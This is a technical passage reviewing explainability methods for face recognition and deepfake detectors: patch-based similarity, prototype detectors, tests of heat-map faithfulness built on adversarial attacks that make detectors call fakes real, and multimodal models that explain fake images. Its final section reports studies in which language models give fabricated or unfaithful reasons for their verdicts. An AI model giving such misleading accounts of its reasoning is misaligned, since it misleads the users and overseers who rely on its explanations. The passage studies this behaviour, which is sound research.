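similarity = (sum over all i and j of aᵢ · bⱼ) / (length of the sum of all aᵢ × length of the sum of all bⱼ)

The sum includes a comparison of every patch of one face with every patch of the other, not just the patch in the same place. With 33 patches per face, that makes 1,089 comparisons.

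Four patches with two numbers each are enough to see how it works:

| Patch | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Nose | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Mouth | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Jaw | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Sum | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |

Both sums have length 5, so the score is (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 24/25, or 0.96. The next table splits the 24 into its parts, with a row for each patch of the first photograph and a column for each patch of the second.

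| | Eyes | Nose | Mouth | Jaw | Total | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Nose | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 0.44 |
| Mouth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.24 |
| Jaw | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −0.12 |

The four shares add up to exactly 0.96. Most of the heat maps described earlier offer no such guarantee.

The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four networks that Ozturk and colleagues trained on the same photographs. BagNet-33 is an older design that also limits receptive fields, to 33 pixels.

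| Benchmark | What varies | ArcFace, whole face | RRFNet, 28 pixels | RRFNet, 56 pixels | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Everyday photographs | 99.82 | 99.77 | 99.75 | 99.67 |
| CFP-FP | Frontal and profile | 99.27 | 99.30 | 99.37 | 98.81 |
| CPLFW | Pose | 94.50 | 94.57 | 94.98 | 93.28 |
| AgeDB | Age | 98.02 | 98.02 | 98.03 | 96.78 |
| CALFW | Age | 95.98 | 96.02 | 95.97 | 95.62 |
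| Eclipse | Lighting | 84.35 | 83.37 | 84.28 | 78.92 |
| Hadrian | Facial hair | 93.70 | 94.47 | 95.80 | 86.15 |
| Average | | 95.09 | 95.07 | 95.46 | 92.75 |

On LFW, ArcFace and RRFNet with small patches differ by about three pairs in 6,000. RRFNet loses a point under difficult lighting with small patches and gains two points on facial hair with large ones. Hiding 40% of the patches during training raised the average for large patches to 95.69%. The usual reply to Rudin had some basis, since BagNet loses more than two points. RRFNet's main drawback is speed. Training took 81 hours with small patches and 49 with large ones, compared with less than 20 for ArcFace, and comparing a pair takes two to three times as long.

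Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A vendor would struggle to reject RRFNet for its accuracy given these results, though the benchmarks test pairs of photographs, not searches through millions. It is less clear whether RRFNet counts as readable.

### What a patch's share leaves out

In the worked example, the largest entry is 5, for the first photograph's nose and the second photograph's eyes. Comparisons between matching regions account for only 9 of the 24. Similarly, in the real system, the most similar patch in the other photograph was in the same place 46% of the time for same-person pairs from LFW, and only 20% of the time for the frontal and profile pairs.

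Some of these are the same feature in a new position after the head has turned. But training also pushes the embeddings for one person towards a common direction, so a nose and an eye can probably score as similar because both embeddings point that way. A share of 0.44 for the nose then means that the nose supports the match with the other face as a whole, though most people would wrongly take it to mean that the two noses look alike.

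Ozturk and colleagues first built a version that is easier to read. It compares each patch only with the patch in the same place, much as a forensic examiner compares nose with nose, and adds up the similarities with fixed weights. With 28-pixel patches its average accuracy was 93.12%, about two points below RRFNet. The largest drop, about four points, was on CPLFW, where pose varies. With 56-pixel patches it reached 95.18%, slightly above ArcFace. This kind of readability therefore reduced accuracy when the patches were small and hardly at all when they were large, but large patches locate the evidence less precisely. A single 56-pixel patch from the middle of the face reached 94.41%, so an officer would learn very little from being told that this patch contributed most.

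The shares also don't predict how the score would change if a patch were removed. In the worked example, removing the jaw lowers the score, even though the jaw's share is negative (−0.12). Without the jaw, the first photograph's sum is (5, 3), with a length of 5.83, and the score falls to 27 / (5.83 × 5), or 0.93. The jaw lowered the top of the fraction, but it also shortened the first sum, which lowered the bottom by more. A developer who wants to know whether the photographs would still match without the jaw has to remove it and run the system again.

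How the network processes the contents of each patch remains opaque. As with the named regions described earlier, a high share for the patches around the eyes could come from the eyes or from a pair of glasses.

Ozturk and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests that track the similarity score itself. On LFW, the small-patch version scored 0.199 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.822 on insertion, where higher is better. Knoche and Rigoll's sliding patches, applied to ArcFace, scored 0.282 and 0.787. xCos did well on deletion, with 0.250, but its insertion score of 0.647 was below the 0.658 that a random map got on ArcFace. These figures come from different networks, which may react differently to masked faces, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the maps alone.

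### Verdicts by example

For images, Rudin suggests a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network has learned to treat as typical of a class. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. Ozturk and colleagues note that this doesn't suit face recognition, because the prototypes belong to classes in the training data and the system has to compare people who weren't in it. The idea suits deepfake detectors better because they have only two classes, real and fake.

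Trinh, Tsang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable and Trustworthy Deepfake Detection via Dynamic Prototypes*, applied it to video. Their detector, DPNet, takes one frame and ten optical flow fields, which record how each pixel moves between frames. An encoder called HRNet turns these into a grid of features. DPNet then compares every cell with 50 prototypes for "real" and 50 for "fake", and keeps the best match for each prototype:

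similarity = 1 / (1 + squared distance between the cell and the prototype)

A perfect match with a prototype scores 1, and a squared distance of 4 scores 0.2. A weighted sum of the 100 similarity scores gives the verdict. During training, Trinh and colleagues regularly replaced each prototype with the closest patch from an actual training video of the same class. A moderator can therefore watch the clip behind each prototype, such as one where the face jitters.

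The next table shows the area under the curve, the percentage chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine video. Trinh and colleagues trained the detectors only on FaceForensics++, so the last three rows show how they perform on datasets not used in training.

| Test videos | Xception | HRNet alone | Prototypes without motion | DPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++, medium compression | 92.30 | – | 97.95 | 99.20 |
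| FaceForensics++, heavy compression | 83.93 | – | 77.19 | 90.91 |
| DeepFakeDetection | 91.27 | 89.35 | 84.46 | 92.44 |
| DeeperForensics | 87.89 | 83.57 | 61.59 | 90.80 |
| Celeb-DF | 63.93 | 61.22 | 69.33 | 68.20 |

DPNet beats both opaque detectors throughout, but much of its lead seems to come from its extra information about movement, so prototypes may still reduce performance. Without motion information, the prototype model scored 22 points lower than plain HRNet on DeeperForensics, whose videos contain many kinds of distortion, and 8 points higher on Celeb-DF. Cutting the prototypes from 50 per class to ten leaves a moderator 20 clips to review instead of 100, which is much easier, but it lowered the result on DeepFakeDetection from 92.44 to 86.19. Trinh and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off between performance and interpretability.

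A video can also resemble examples of both classes. Trinh and colleagues checked whether similarity to prototypes of the class DPNet had rejected stayed low throughout the video, and it did in only 64.75% of cases. In the rest, a user could find a fairly close match to an example of the rejected class.

Even a close match can mislead, because DPNet measures likeness between lists of numbers. A person watching the two clips may notice that both jaws jitter, even though the network responded to similar compression. To show what a prototype had captured, Trinh and colleagues made a heat map after the fact from gradients of its similarity score, so Rudin's objection to such maps applies to the part of the explanation that a person sees. A better check would be to steady the jaw in the video and see whether the similarity score drops.

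*ProtoExplorer*, a later tool, lets experts inspect DPNet's prototypes and delete or replace the ones that make no sense to them. *Interpretable-through-prototypes deepfake detection for diffusion models* (Aghasanli, Kangin and Angelov, 2023) extended the prototype approach to images from diffusion models, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion. According to *PUDD* (2024), which presents another prototype detector, a common weakness of these systems is the time it takes to retrain them for new classes or new people. This is a serious drawback because new forgery methods keep appearing.

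Other papers use "prototype" to mean something harder to interpret. In *Generalize Your Face Forgery Detectors* (2024), a prototype is the average of the features of all stored samples that the detector has assigned to a class. This average helps the detector adapt to new forgeries, but a journalist can't watch it like a clip. *Beyond Shortcut Learning* (2026) proposes learned prototypes that are orthogonal (at right angles to one another) to represent the range of possible forgeries. It aims to stop detectors from relying on accidental patterns in their training data. Such prototypes may well make detectors more accurate, but they explain a verdict only if someone can connect them to examples people can see.

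## How are deepfake detectors' heat maps made and tested?

People use a deepfake detector's heat map to find out where someone altered the image and what the detector relied on. These can be completely different, but researchers often treat them as the same.

Suppose a forger changes only the mouth in a video of a politician. The forger's program cuts out the lower half of her face, draws a new mouth on it and blends the piece back in, which leaves a faint edge along the jaw. The forgery mask marks only the mouth. The detector gives the frame a 0.95 probability of being fake because of the edge, and barely responds to the mouth.

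| Area the map marks | Share of the map inside the forgery mask | Fake probability after someone repairs that area |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw | 5% | 0.20 |
| Mouth | 90% | 0.94 |

The jaw map is faithful but fails a comparison with the mask, while the mouth map passes even though the mouth barely affected the detector's decision. A developer needs the jaw map because it shows that the detector would miss a forgery with a cleaner edge. A journalist who wants to know what the forger changed would prefer the mouth map, but a model trained to mark altered pixels would probably help her more than any explanation of a classifier.

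### Making the map

A detector takes one image and outputs class probabilities, so Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE and SHAP work on it without the changes that face recognition requires. Researchers also use SOBOL, a black-box method named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. It blurs different parts of the image by different amounts and calculates how much of the variation in the score comes from each region:

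index of a region = average variance when only that region changes / total variance of the score

A detector might need only one forged region to recognise a fake. Suppose its score is 0.9 if the eyes, the mouth or both are visible, and 0.1 if both are blurred. The variance over these four cases is 0.12. With the mouth visible, blurring the eyes changes nothing, so the variance is 0. With the mouth blurred, blurring the eyes lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, a variance of 0.16. The average of these two variances is 0.08, so the index for the eyes is 0.08 / 0.12, or 0.67, and the index for the mouth is the same. Blurring one region at a time would have given both regions an index of zero, because the other region would have kept the score at 0.9.

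However, a variance has no sign, so the forehead also gets a high index if blurring it raises the fake probability. A moderator could then mistake evidence that the face is genuine for evidence of forgery.

These methods highlight different regions when applied to deepfake detectors, just as they do with face recognition systems. *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models* (Gowrisankar and Thing, 2023) shows three maps for one genuine face and one detector. SOBOL marks the area around the left eye, Grad-CAM the nose, and LIME some of the hair.

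### Comparing the map with the forgery

Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, proposed measures for both the look of a map and its overlap with the forgery. Three of them concern its look:

- Smoothness is the average difference between neighbouring pixels and frames, where lower is better.
- Locality is how widely the map spreads around its centre, calculated from the covariance of the pixel positions. Lower is again better, so a map that correctly marks two distant flaws scores badly.
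- Sparsity is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. With four pixels, a map that puts all its weight on one scores 0.75 and a map that spreads it evenly scores 0.

A map that always showed the same small blob in the middle of the face would do very well on all three, so they can't show that a map is faithful or even that it marks the forgery.

To measure how well heat maps overlap the altered part of a face, Baldassarre and colleagues made fakes in which that part was known. They copied only the eyes, only the nose or only the mouth into a genuine video from an aligned fake of it. They then measured what share of the heat map's weight, and of its 100 brightest pixels, fell inside the copied part.

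They concede that a detector may use evidence outside the altered region, for instance when a smiling mouth doesn't match frowning eyes. They still treat the altered region as the correct answer, because someone who asks why a video is fake expects to see the visible manipulation. That is reasonable for this user, but it means the overlap measures don't test faithfulness. They tested faithfulness with a deletion test, which they used to choose among four gradient methods. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the video, scored best at 41.25%, against 42.54% for plain gradients (lower is better).

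The table shows their results, as percentages, on videos from the DeepFake Detection Challenge. S3D is a convolutional network for video, and MViT is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of a video starting in the network's first layer.

| Detector | Detection (area under the curve) | Sparsity | Map weight inside the part | Top 100 pixels inside the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | 89.0 | 74.9 | 17.4 | 29.4 |
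| S3D, trained on blurred videos | 81.8 | 75.6 | 17.4 | 26.3 |
| S3D, with a penalty for uneven activations | 87.4 | 77.4 | 17.7 | 34.5 |
| MViT | 96.4 | 80.4 | 22.1 | 36.0 |

MViT has the best detection and the best overlap. Blurring the training videos was meant to make the detector use clues that people can see, but it lowered detection by seven points and didn't improve the overlap.

These overlaps don't clearly show that the maps followed the forgery from one part of the face to another. Each video has an eye version, a nose version and a mouth version, and the three regions don't overlap. A map that stayed the same for all three would therefore have an average overlap equal to a third of the weight it put on the eyes, nose and mouth together. With 52% of its weight there, it would match S3D's 17.4%, and with all of its weight there, it would reach 33.3%. Only two figures in the table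 exceed 33.3%, the 34.5% and 36.0% for the brightest pixels, and their standard deviations over three training runs were 1.9 and 3.4 points. No detector exceeded 33.3% on a second dataset, which none of them had trained on.

Other overlap figures have similar problems. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that for 82% of the fakes its detector caught, the forgery mask overlapped "meaningfully" with either a Grad-CAM map or a map of forensic traces such as compression errors. Because either map counts, the figure would reach 82% even if each map overlapped only 58% of the time, independently of the other. In one example, Grad-CAM marked the mouth and eyes while the forensic map marked the jawline. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach* treats the two maps as complementary, but the difference could also mean that Grad-CAM doesn't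 show everything the detector used.

*RLDF* (2026) provides better evidence that a heat map can follow a forgery's location. Its dataset of partial face swaps covers eight swap methods and seven facial regions. MaskNet, a component of its detector, gives each patch of a 16 by 16 grid a forgery score and is trained using only the labels "real" and "fake". When only the eyes came from another face, the high scores clustered at the eyes. They spread as the swapped region grew, so the map wasn't just highlighting the same area every time. However, the published maps are averages over all the test images for each method and region, so they don't show how often the map for a single image misses the swapped region. MaskNet's scores are also part of the detector's own calculation, so the result doesn't apply to Grad-CAM or LIME.

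### Which maps people liked

Baldassarre and colleagues also asked 34 people to rate four ways of displaying the same heat map: a cleaned-up version, an ellipse around its centre, a set of highlighted blobs, and a face whose named parts were shaded by importance. Each person saw ten videos and rated each display from 0 (no help in detecting the deepfake) to 5 (made it easy to detect). The more structured the display, the more people liked it, and they liked the named parts best.

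This measures plausibility. The participants didn't have to decide whether a video was fake, and Baldassarre and colleagues' example shows the genuine video next to the forged one. Someone who already knows which video is fake can easily feel that a heat map shading the mouth would have helped them spot it.

The favourite display also discards information. The software that outlines the parts recognises eyes, nose, mouth and ears, and labels the rest "face" or "background". In the politician's video, the display would spread a sharp line along the jaw over the whole "face" region, hiding the one clue the detector had used.

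### Attacking where the genuine face points

Gowrisankar and Thing first showed that the usual deletion test of faithfulness fails on deepfakes. They used XceptionNet, a detector that recognised 84% of their DeepFakes frames from FaceForensics++. They blacked out, randomised or blurred the 15% of pixels that a map ranked highest. If the maps were right, the detector should then have caught fewer fakes, but it caught more, whichever of five explanation methods had made the map.

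Masked face images are always unusual, but this is a bigger problem for deepfake detectors because they are built to detect signs of tampering. Covering the forger's traces on a cheek with a black patch adds a new sign of tampering.

The insertion test did no better. On Celeb-DF, another collection of face swaps, XceptionNet classified 74.8% of completely blurred fakes as fake. Restoring the 15% of pixels ranked highest by a map should have raised this figure, but it fell to 20.6% with SOBOL's map and rose to 97.2% with RISE's. These results also cast some doubt on Baldassarre and colleagues' choice of SmoothGrad, which was based on a lead of about one point in a deletion test.

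The alternative that Gowrisankar and Thing propose uses an adversarial attack, as FAME does. It works as follows:

1. Take a fake frame and the genuine frame it came from, and make a heat map for the genuine one.
2. Divide the fake into 100 segments of similar pixels, and pick the segment where the genuine frame's map is brightest on average.
3. Alter only that segment until the detector calls the fake "real", or until 50 steps have passed.
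4. Repeat this for all the fakes and count how many the detector still catches. Fewer is better for the explanation method.

The attack needs only the detector's outputs. At each step it tries n random noise patterns, u, and estimates which way to move the pixels:

estimated gradient = sum over the patterns of [P(real) with +σu − P(real) with −σu] × u / (2nσ)

Here σ is 0.001, so the trial noise is tiny. Each pixel then moves by one level on the 256-level brightness scale in the direction that makes "real" more probable. Gowrisankar and Thing set a maximum distortion of 16 levels, but their algorithm as printed applies this limit to each one-level step, not to the total. Unless their code differs, 50 steps could move a pixel by 50 levels.

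The table shows the percentage of fakes that XceptionNet still caught. XRAI is a white-box method that adds up gradients within segments.

| Map used for the attack | DeepFakes | DeepFakes, larger images | Face2Face | FaceSwap | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.0 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 98.9 | 80.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.3 | 64.5 | 42.8 | 83.0 | 21.9 |
| SOBOL | 53.1 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 88.0 | 27.3 |
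| XRAI | 57.1 | 76.6 | 75.6 | 89.6 | 19.6 |
| RISE | 58.5 | 73.7 | 72.3 | 88.4 | 28.6 |
| LIME | 61.6 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 25.2 |

Altering about 1% of the pixels was often enough to fool the detector. Grad-CAM did best on all the FaceForensics++ forgeries, and LIME mostly did worst. But XRAI fell from third place to last when the image width increased from 256 to 299 pixels, the size XceptionNet was built for, and XRAI did best on Celeb-DF. On MesoNet, an older and smaller detector with a separately trained version for each forgery type, the best methods were XRAI for DeepFakes, LIME for Face2Face and RISE for FaceSwap. I wouldn't use these rankings to choose a method for a new detector.

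The test requires the original of every fake, but moderators almost never have it and many datasets don't include it. Gowrisankar and Thing also note that the test may not work on detectors trained to resist such attacks.

### Attacking where the fake's own map points

Tsigos and colleagues object to judging explanations of fakes by maps of genuine frames. In the politician's video, the genuine frame has no blending edge, so its map can't show that the detector reacted to one. They instead map the fake itself and attack the segments ranked highest, so they don't need the original.

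Their detector is EfficientNetV2, an image classifier that they trained further on FaceForensics++ to recognise its four types of forgery. They tested it on 1,270 frames of each type, ten from each of 127 videos. The five explanation methods were LIME, SHAP, SOBOL, RISE and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that counts only the gradients that would raise the score. They divided each frame into about 50 segments and attacked the one, two or three that the explanation method ranked highest. The table shows the percentage of fakes that the detector still got right after an attack on the top three.

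| Map used for the attack | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.8 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 92.4 |
| LIME | 24.5 | 48.4 | 55.9 | 19.7 |
| SHAP | 45.0 | 63.7 | 54.3 | 34.4 |
| SOBOL | 49.0 | 51.2 | 57.4 | 31.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 43.2 |
| RISE | 68.6 | 62.2 | 73.4 | 51.3 |

LIME performs best by a clear margin on DeepFakes and NeuralTextures and by a narrow one on Face2Face, but SHAP performs better on FaceSwap. LIME's lead is small when the attack covers only one segment. On DeepFakes, a one-segment attack lowers the detector's accuracy to 73.5% with LIME and 75.0% with SOBOL. LIME's advantage therefore comes mostly from the segments it ranks second and third.

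Tsigos and colleagues also measured how far the detector's score fell, which they call sufficiency. After an attack on three segments of the DeepFakes frames, the score fell by an average of 0.54 with LIME, 0.40 with SHAP, 0.35 with SOBOL, 0.31 with Grad-CAM++ and 0.22 with RISE. These results mostly agree with the accuracy results, as expected, because both come from the same attack.

LIME also had an advantage in the set-up. It hides segments and scores each one, and Tsigos and colleagues gave it the same segments that the attack later used. The other methods did not use these segments, so their maps were averaged over each segment afterwards. SOBOL, for example, worked on a grid of 8 by 8 squares, and a square that straddles two segments blurs the difference between them. Running SOBOL on the segments, or attacking squares instead, would show how much of LIME's lead remains without this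 advantage.

### Filling gaps with adversarial pixels

LIME, SHAP, SOBOL and RISE all make their maps by hiding parts of the image, so black or blurred patches can distort the maps as well as the tests. In *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025) instead replace each hidden region with the same region from an altered copy of the fake. They make this copy by attacking the whole image for up to 80 steps, aiming for a version that looks the same to a person but that the detector classifies as real.

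In the politician's video, a grey patch over the jaw would cover the blending edge but add four new edges. In the adversarial copy, the jaw still looks normal, but its pixels are changed just enough to weaken the detector's response.

The table gives the percentage of fakes the detector still identified correctly after an attack on the top three segments. The first figure is for the ordinary filling and the second is for the adversarial filling, and lower figures are better.

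| Method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 24.5 → 20.5 | 48.4 → 39.2 | 55.9 → 37.8 | 19.7 → 5.6 |
| SHAP | 45.0 → 24.9 | 63.7 → 48.2 | 54.3 → 43.0 | 34.4 → 12.9 |
| SOBOL | 49.0 → 38.3 | 51.2 → 55.5 | 57.4 → 50.6 | 31.3 → 15.2 |
| RISE | 68.6 → 61.8 | 62.2 → 78.4 | 73.4 → 83.0 | 51.3 → 32.2 |

LIME and SHAP improved on every type of forgery, whether the attack covered one, two or three segments. SOBOL got slightly worse on Face2Face. RISE improved on DeepFakes and NeuralTextures but got much worse on the other two forgery types, so the new filling is not a safe default for every method.

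It is also slower. On one graphics card, LIME's time per image rose from 4.4 to 20.8 seconds, and SOBOL's from 0.4 to 16.9 seconds. That is probably too slow for a moderator with a long queue, though a journalist checking one suspect frame could wait.

### How far to trust the attacks

The 2025 improvement may partly reflect a resemblance between the method and the test. Tsigos and colleagues reply that the two don't overlap, because the attack that makes the filling changes the whole image while the attack in the test changes only the top segments. I don't find this fully convincing, because both attacks use the same procedure on the same detector with the same step size. The new filling makes a region look important if that kind of noise there changes the score, and the test measures the same effect. The losses for RISE show that the resemblance doesn't guarantee a better result, but it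 would be surprising if it didn't help.

A more basic problem, which FAME shares, is that the pixels that most easily change a score aren't necessarily the ones that produced it. In the politician's video, the detector reacted to the edge of the jaw, but noise on the eyes might make the face look genuine enough to outweigh that edge, so a map highlighting the eyes would pass the test.

Some of Tsigos and colleagues' own results suggest that this happens. They ran both their test and Gowrisankar and Thing's on the same 150 frames of each forgery type. LIME won their test on all four types, while SOBOL won the other on three and SHAP on one. On DeepFakes, LIME came first in one test and last in the other:

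| Method | Fakes still caught, attack guided by the fake's map | Fakes still caught, attack guided by the genuine frame's map |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 10.1% | 36.7% |
| SHAP | 17.7% | 24.7% |
| SOBOL | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| RISE | 53.8% | 28.5% |

For SOBOL, Grad-CAM++ and RISE, attacks on the fake worked better when guided by the map of the genuine frame than by the map of the fake itself. Leaving LIME aside, this was true in 14 of the 16 combinations of method and forgery type. If both attacks covered the same area, either these maps of fakes are poor, or the best place to disguise a fake often differs from the place that led the detector to flag it. In the second case, a fall in accuracy after an attack is weak evidence that a map is faithful. Tsigos and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two tests to their different conditions, and prefer their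 own test because it explains the decisions users want explained. That is a good reason to make maps of fakes, but it doesn't show that the attack measures their faithfulness correctly.

Like Lu and colleagues' deletion tests, both attacks lack a simple baseline for comparison, such as a map that always marks the nose. Some segments of a face are probably easy to attack whatever the map shows, so a fall from 97.8% to 49.0% could be a success for SOBOL or close to what attacking randomly chosen segments would give.

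The evidence for LIME also comes from one detector and one dataset. Tsigos and colleagues point out that results for one detector may not hold for others, and Gowrisankar and Thing's tests, in which the best method varied, support this. The detector was trained on the same four forgery methods used in the test, all from 2019 or earlier.

FaceForensics++ allows a more direct test, because every fake in it has a genuine original. A researcher could paste the genuine pixels back into the region the map marks, then do the same for other regions of equal size. If the fake probability falls most for the marked region, the detector was relying on something there. The edges of the pasted regions could look like tampering, but they would appear in every comparison. In the politician's video, restoring the jaw would remove the original edge and lower the fake probability, while restoring the mouth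 would hardly change it.

### Newer forgeries

Much of the newer work still uses heat maps without testing them. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses Grad-CAM and LIME to check that its detector doesn't depend on shortcuts such as compression traces. The maps mostly mark the eyes, nose, mouth and edges of the face, which the paper treats as a good sign. But compression leaves traces in those areas too, so the maps can't rule out a shortcut. The Grad-CAM maps also cover only the branch of the detector that processes the image, not the branch that processes its frequencies. *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) is more cautious, acknowledging that its maps still need stronger verification and that its classifier may have learned differences between the source of the genuine images and the generator of the fake ones.

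Heat maps are even harder to test on fakes collected from the internet, because these rarely come with masks or originals. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) shows Grad-CAM maps for six images from Deepfake-Eval-2024, which was collected this way. The maps for a transformer more often marked several large, separate areas, while those for two convolutional networks each concentrated on one smaller area. Reviewers had often labelled the images by how trustworthy the source was or whether the picture looked edited, so some images may have no altered region to mark.

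*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026), a single-author preprint, comes closest to testing faithfulness on newer generators, though it doesn't repeat the attacks. It tests detectors trained on face swaps against forgeries from a range of generators, including diffusion models. Grad-CAM was more faithful for generators whose fakes the detector could better separate from genuine images, with a linear correlation of 0.94.

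Biswas avoids the usual deletion score, which measures how far the fake probability falls when part of the face is hidden, because that probability saturates near 1. Suppose a detector's output for "fake" is 10 and its output for "real" is 0, so the fake probability is 0.99995. If hiding the mouth lowers the "fake" output by 4, the probability falls by only 0.002. If the "fake" output had started at 2, the same change would have lowered the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. Deletion scores therefore make maps look worse when the detector is most confident. Biswas compares the ranking of regions instead of the size of the fall. The same objection applies to Tsigos and colleagues' sufficiency scores, which also depend on the detector's initial confidence.

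If the correlation holds for other explanation methods, heat maps are least reliable on unfamiliar forgeries, where a moderator most needs help. Similarly, participants in Baldassarre and colleagues' study were generally dissatisfied with every display when the detector performed poorly. A platform won't usually know which generator made a video, but Biswas found that the average uncertainty in a detector's probabilities over a batch of images tracks the detector's performance, and measuring it requires no labels. A platform could use this measure to identify batches that the detector handles badly and send those videos to a moderator without heat maps.

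## Can a language model explain why an image looks fake?

A heat map can mark the jaw in a forged video, but it doesn't show whether the problem there is a seam, a patch of blur or a shadow that falls the wrong way. A multimodal language model can describe the problem in words, but it can also describe problems that aren't there, and these false descriptions read much like the accurate ones.

### How the reasons come about

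The model cuts an image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a visual token. It then writes its answer one text token (roughly a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given the image, the question and the answer so far. It produces both its verdict ("fake") and its stated reason (such as a "seam") this way, so the reason may not describe what made "fake" probable.

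The reasons a language model gives can influence its verdict only if it writes them first, because it then calculates the verdict from text that includes them. Even then, the image alone may have made one verdict far more probable from the start.

The simplest method is to ask a general model why an image looks fake. This needs no training data, but the model often detects fakes poorly. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on images paired with written explanations, so it learns to produce similar text. With reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers for each image, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

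### Explanations by writers who know the answer

Fine-tuning takes thousands of written explanations. Researchers mostly have other models write them, and they usually tell those models the answer.

*XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection, with 470,000 genuine images and 530,000 fakes showing people, objects and scenes rather than only faces. Editing models changed photographs according to instructions such as enlarging a potted plant on a desk. Another model listed the visible differences between the original and the result, and a text-only model compared that list with the instruction. This check removed 56.5% of about 609,000 candidates because the edit was missing or too much else had changed. Half of the final fakes are copies of the other half with added compression, noise or similar damage.

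For each fake, one of four models then wrote a detailed explanation using the fake, the original photograph, the edit instruction and the list of differences. A short explanation in plain language was then based on the detailed one.

During training, the detector receives only the fake image, not the original. In one example, an editing model had replaced a stone wall with a wooden picket fence, and nobody would find the fence odd without knowing about the wall. If the training explanation calls the fence suspicious, the detector learns to flag ordinary fences. When Narang and colleagues showed people the fakes that had passed the check, the viewers labelled them real 44.9% of the time and manipulated 46.1% of the time. Someone who knows where to look may still find a flaw, but many of these explanations probably list signs that an unprompted viewer would miss.

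Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, relied more on people. Six annotators drew boxes around the flaws in fake images and briefly described each flaw. They knew the images were fake and, for edited images, also had the editing instruction. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, turned their notes into paragraphs.

| Work | Images | Who wrote the explanations | What the writers had |
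|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | People, objects and scenes | One of four models; people for 2,000 of the fakes | The original photograph; the models also had the instruction and the differences |
| Kuckreja and colleagues | General images | Annotators, then GPT-4o-mini | The true label, and the instruction for edited images |
| Li, Xu and Chen (2026), in *VIGIL* | Faces | A language model, with experts checking | Anomaly scores for parts of the face, and several models' descriptions |

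Telling the writer of an explanation whether the image is real or fake keeps arguments for the wrong verdict out of the training data. But these explanations don't record what a detector used to reach its verdict, so a model that imitates them may learn to point out actual flaws in an image without learning to report its own reasons.

### Three ways to be wrong

In the forged video of a politician described earlier, the new mouth left a faint edge along her jaw. A model might classify a frame as fake because of that edge but give mismatched earrings as the reason. If the earrings do match, anyone who looks at the frame can see that the explanation is false.

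Suppose the model's explanation is instead that the woman's teeth run together, and they do. The explanation is grounded, but it is unfaithful if the model would have given the same verdict had her teeth looked normal. Looking at the frame can't show whether it would have.

Another model might wrongly classify the frame as genuine because the skin tone is even and the mouth blends in smoothly. The explanation is fluent, and parts of it may be true, since a good forgery also has even skin.

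*Look Before You Judge* (Chen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of a general model's verdicts and explanations. The model judged a manipulated face authentic because it found no seams or mismatched textures, although annotators had marked blending flaws around the eyes, nose and mouth. It judged a genuine face manipulated because of an "unnaturally smooth" hairline. In a third case, which the paper labels "Verdict correct, Reasoning fabricated", it flagged a manipulated face for its straight, uniform hair and blurred background. "Fabricated" may be too harsh for the comment about hair, because annotators had marked unnatural texture on the upper head.

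Models that rarely answer "fake" often give reasons for a wrong verdict. In a test by Kuckreja and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, correctly identified 96.6% of genuine images but only 34.5% of fakes. A user who asked it to explain its answers would have received reasons to think the image was genuine for about two-thirds of the fakes.

### Inspecting one region at a time

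Chen and colleagues try to improve explanations without any training. Their method uses attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token, including each visual token, contributes to the next piece of text. For one of their models, it works as follows:

1. Have the model write an answer about the image, and record how much attention the answer gives to each of 256 squares. Repeat this with the same text and a blurred copy of the image.
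2. Give each square a value, which is its attention in the original minus its attention in the blurred copy, or zero if that is negative. A square that falls from 0.010 to 0.004 gets 0.006. High values suggest that fine detail there affects the model.
3. Keep the top 15% of squares and group neighbouring ones into at most three regions.
4. Ask the model about each region separately, while shifting some attention from the text it has already written to that region.
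5. Drop weak and duplicate observations. Give the model the rest as tentative clues, together with the whole image, and ask for a verdict.

This takes about 20 seconds per image instead of 13.5. It also needs access to the model's attention, so it doesn't work on commercial models available only through a website or programming interface.

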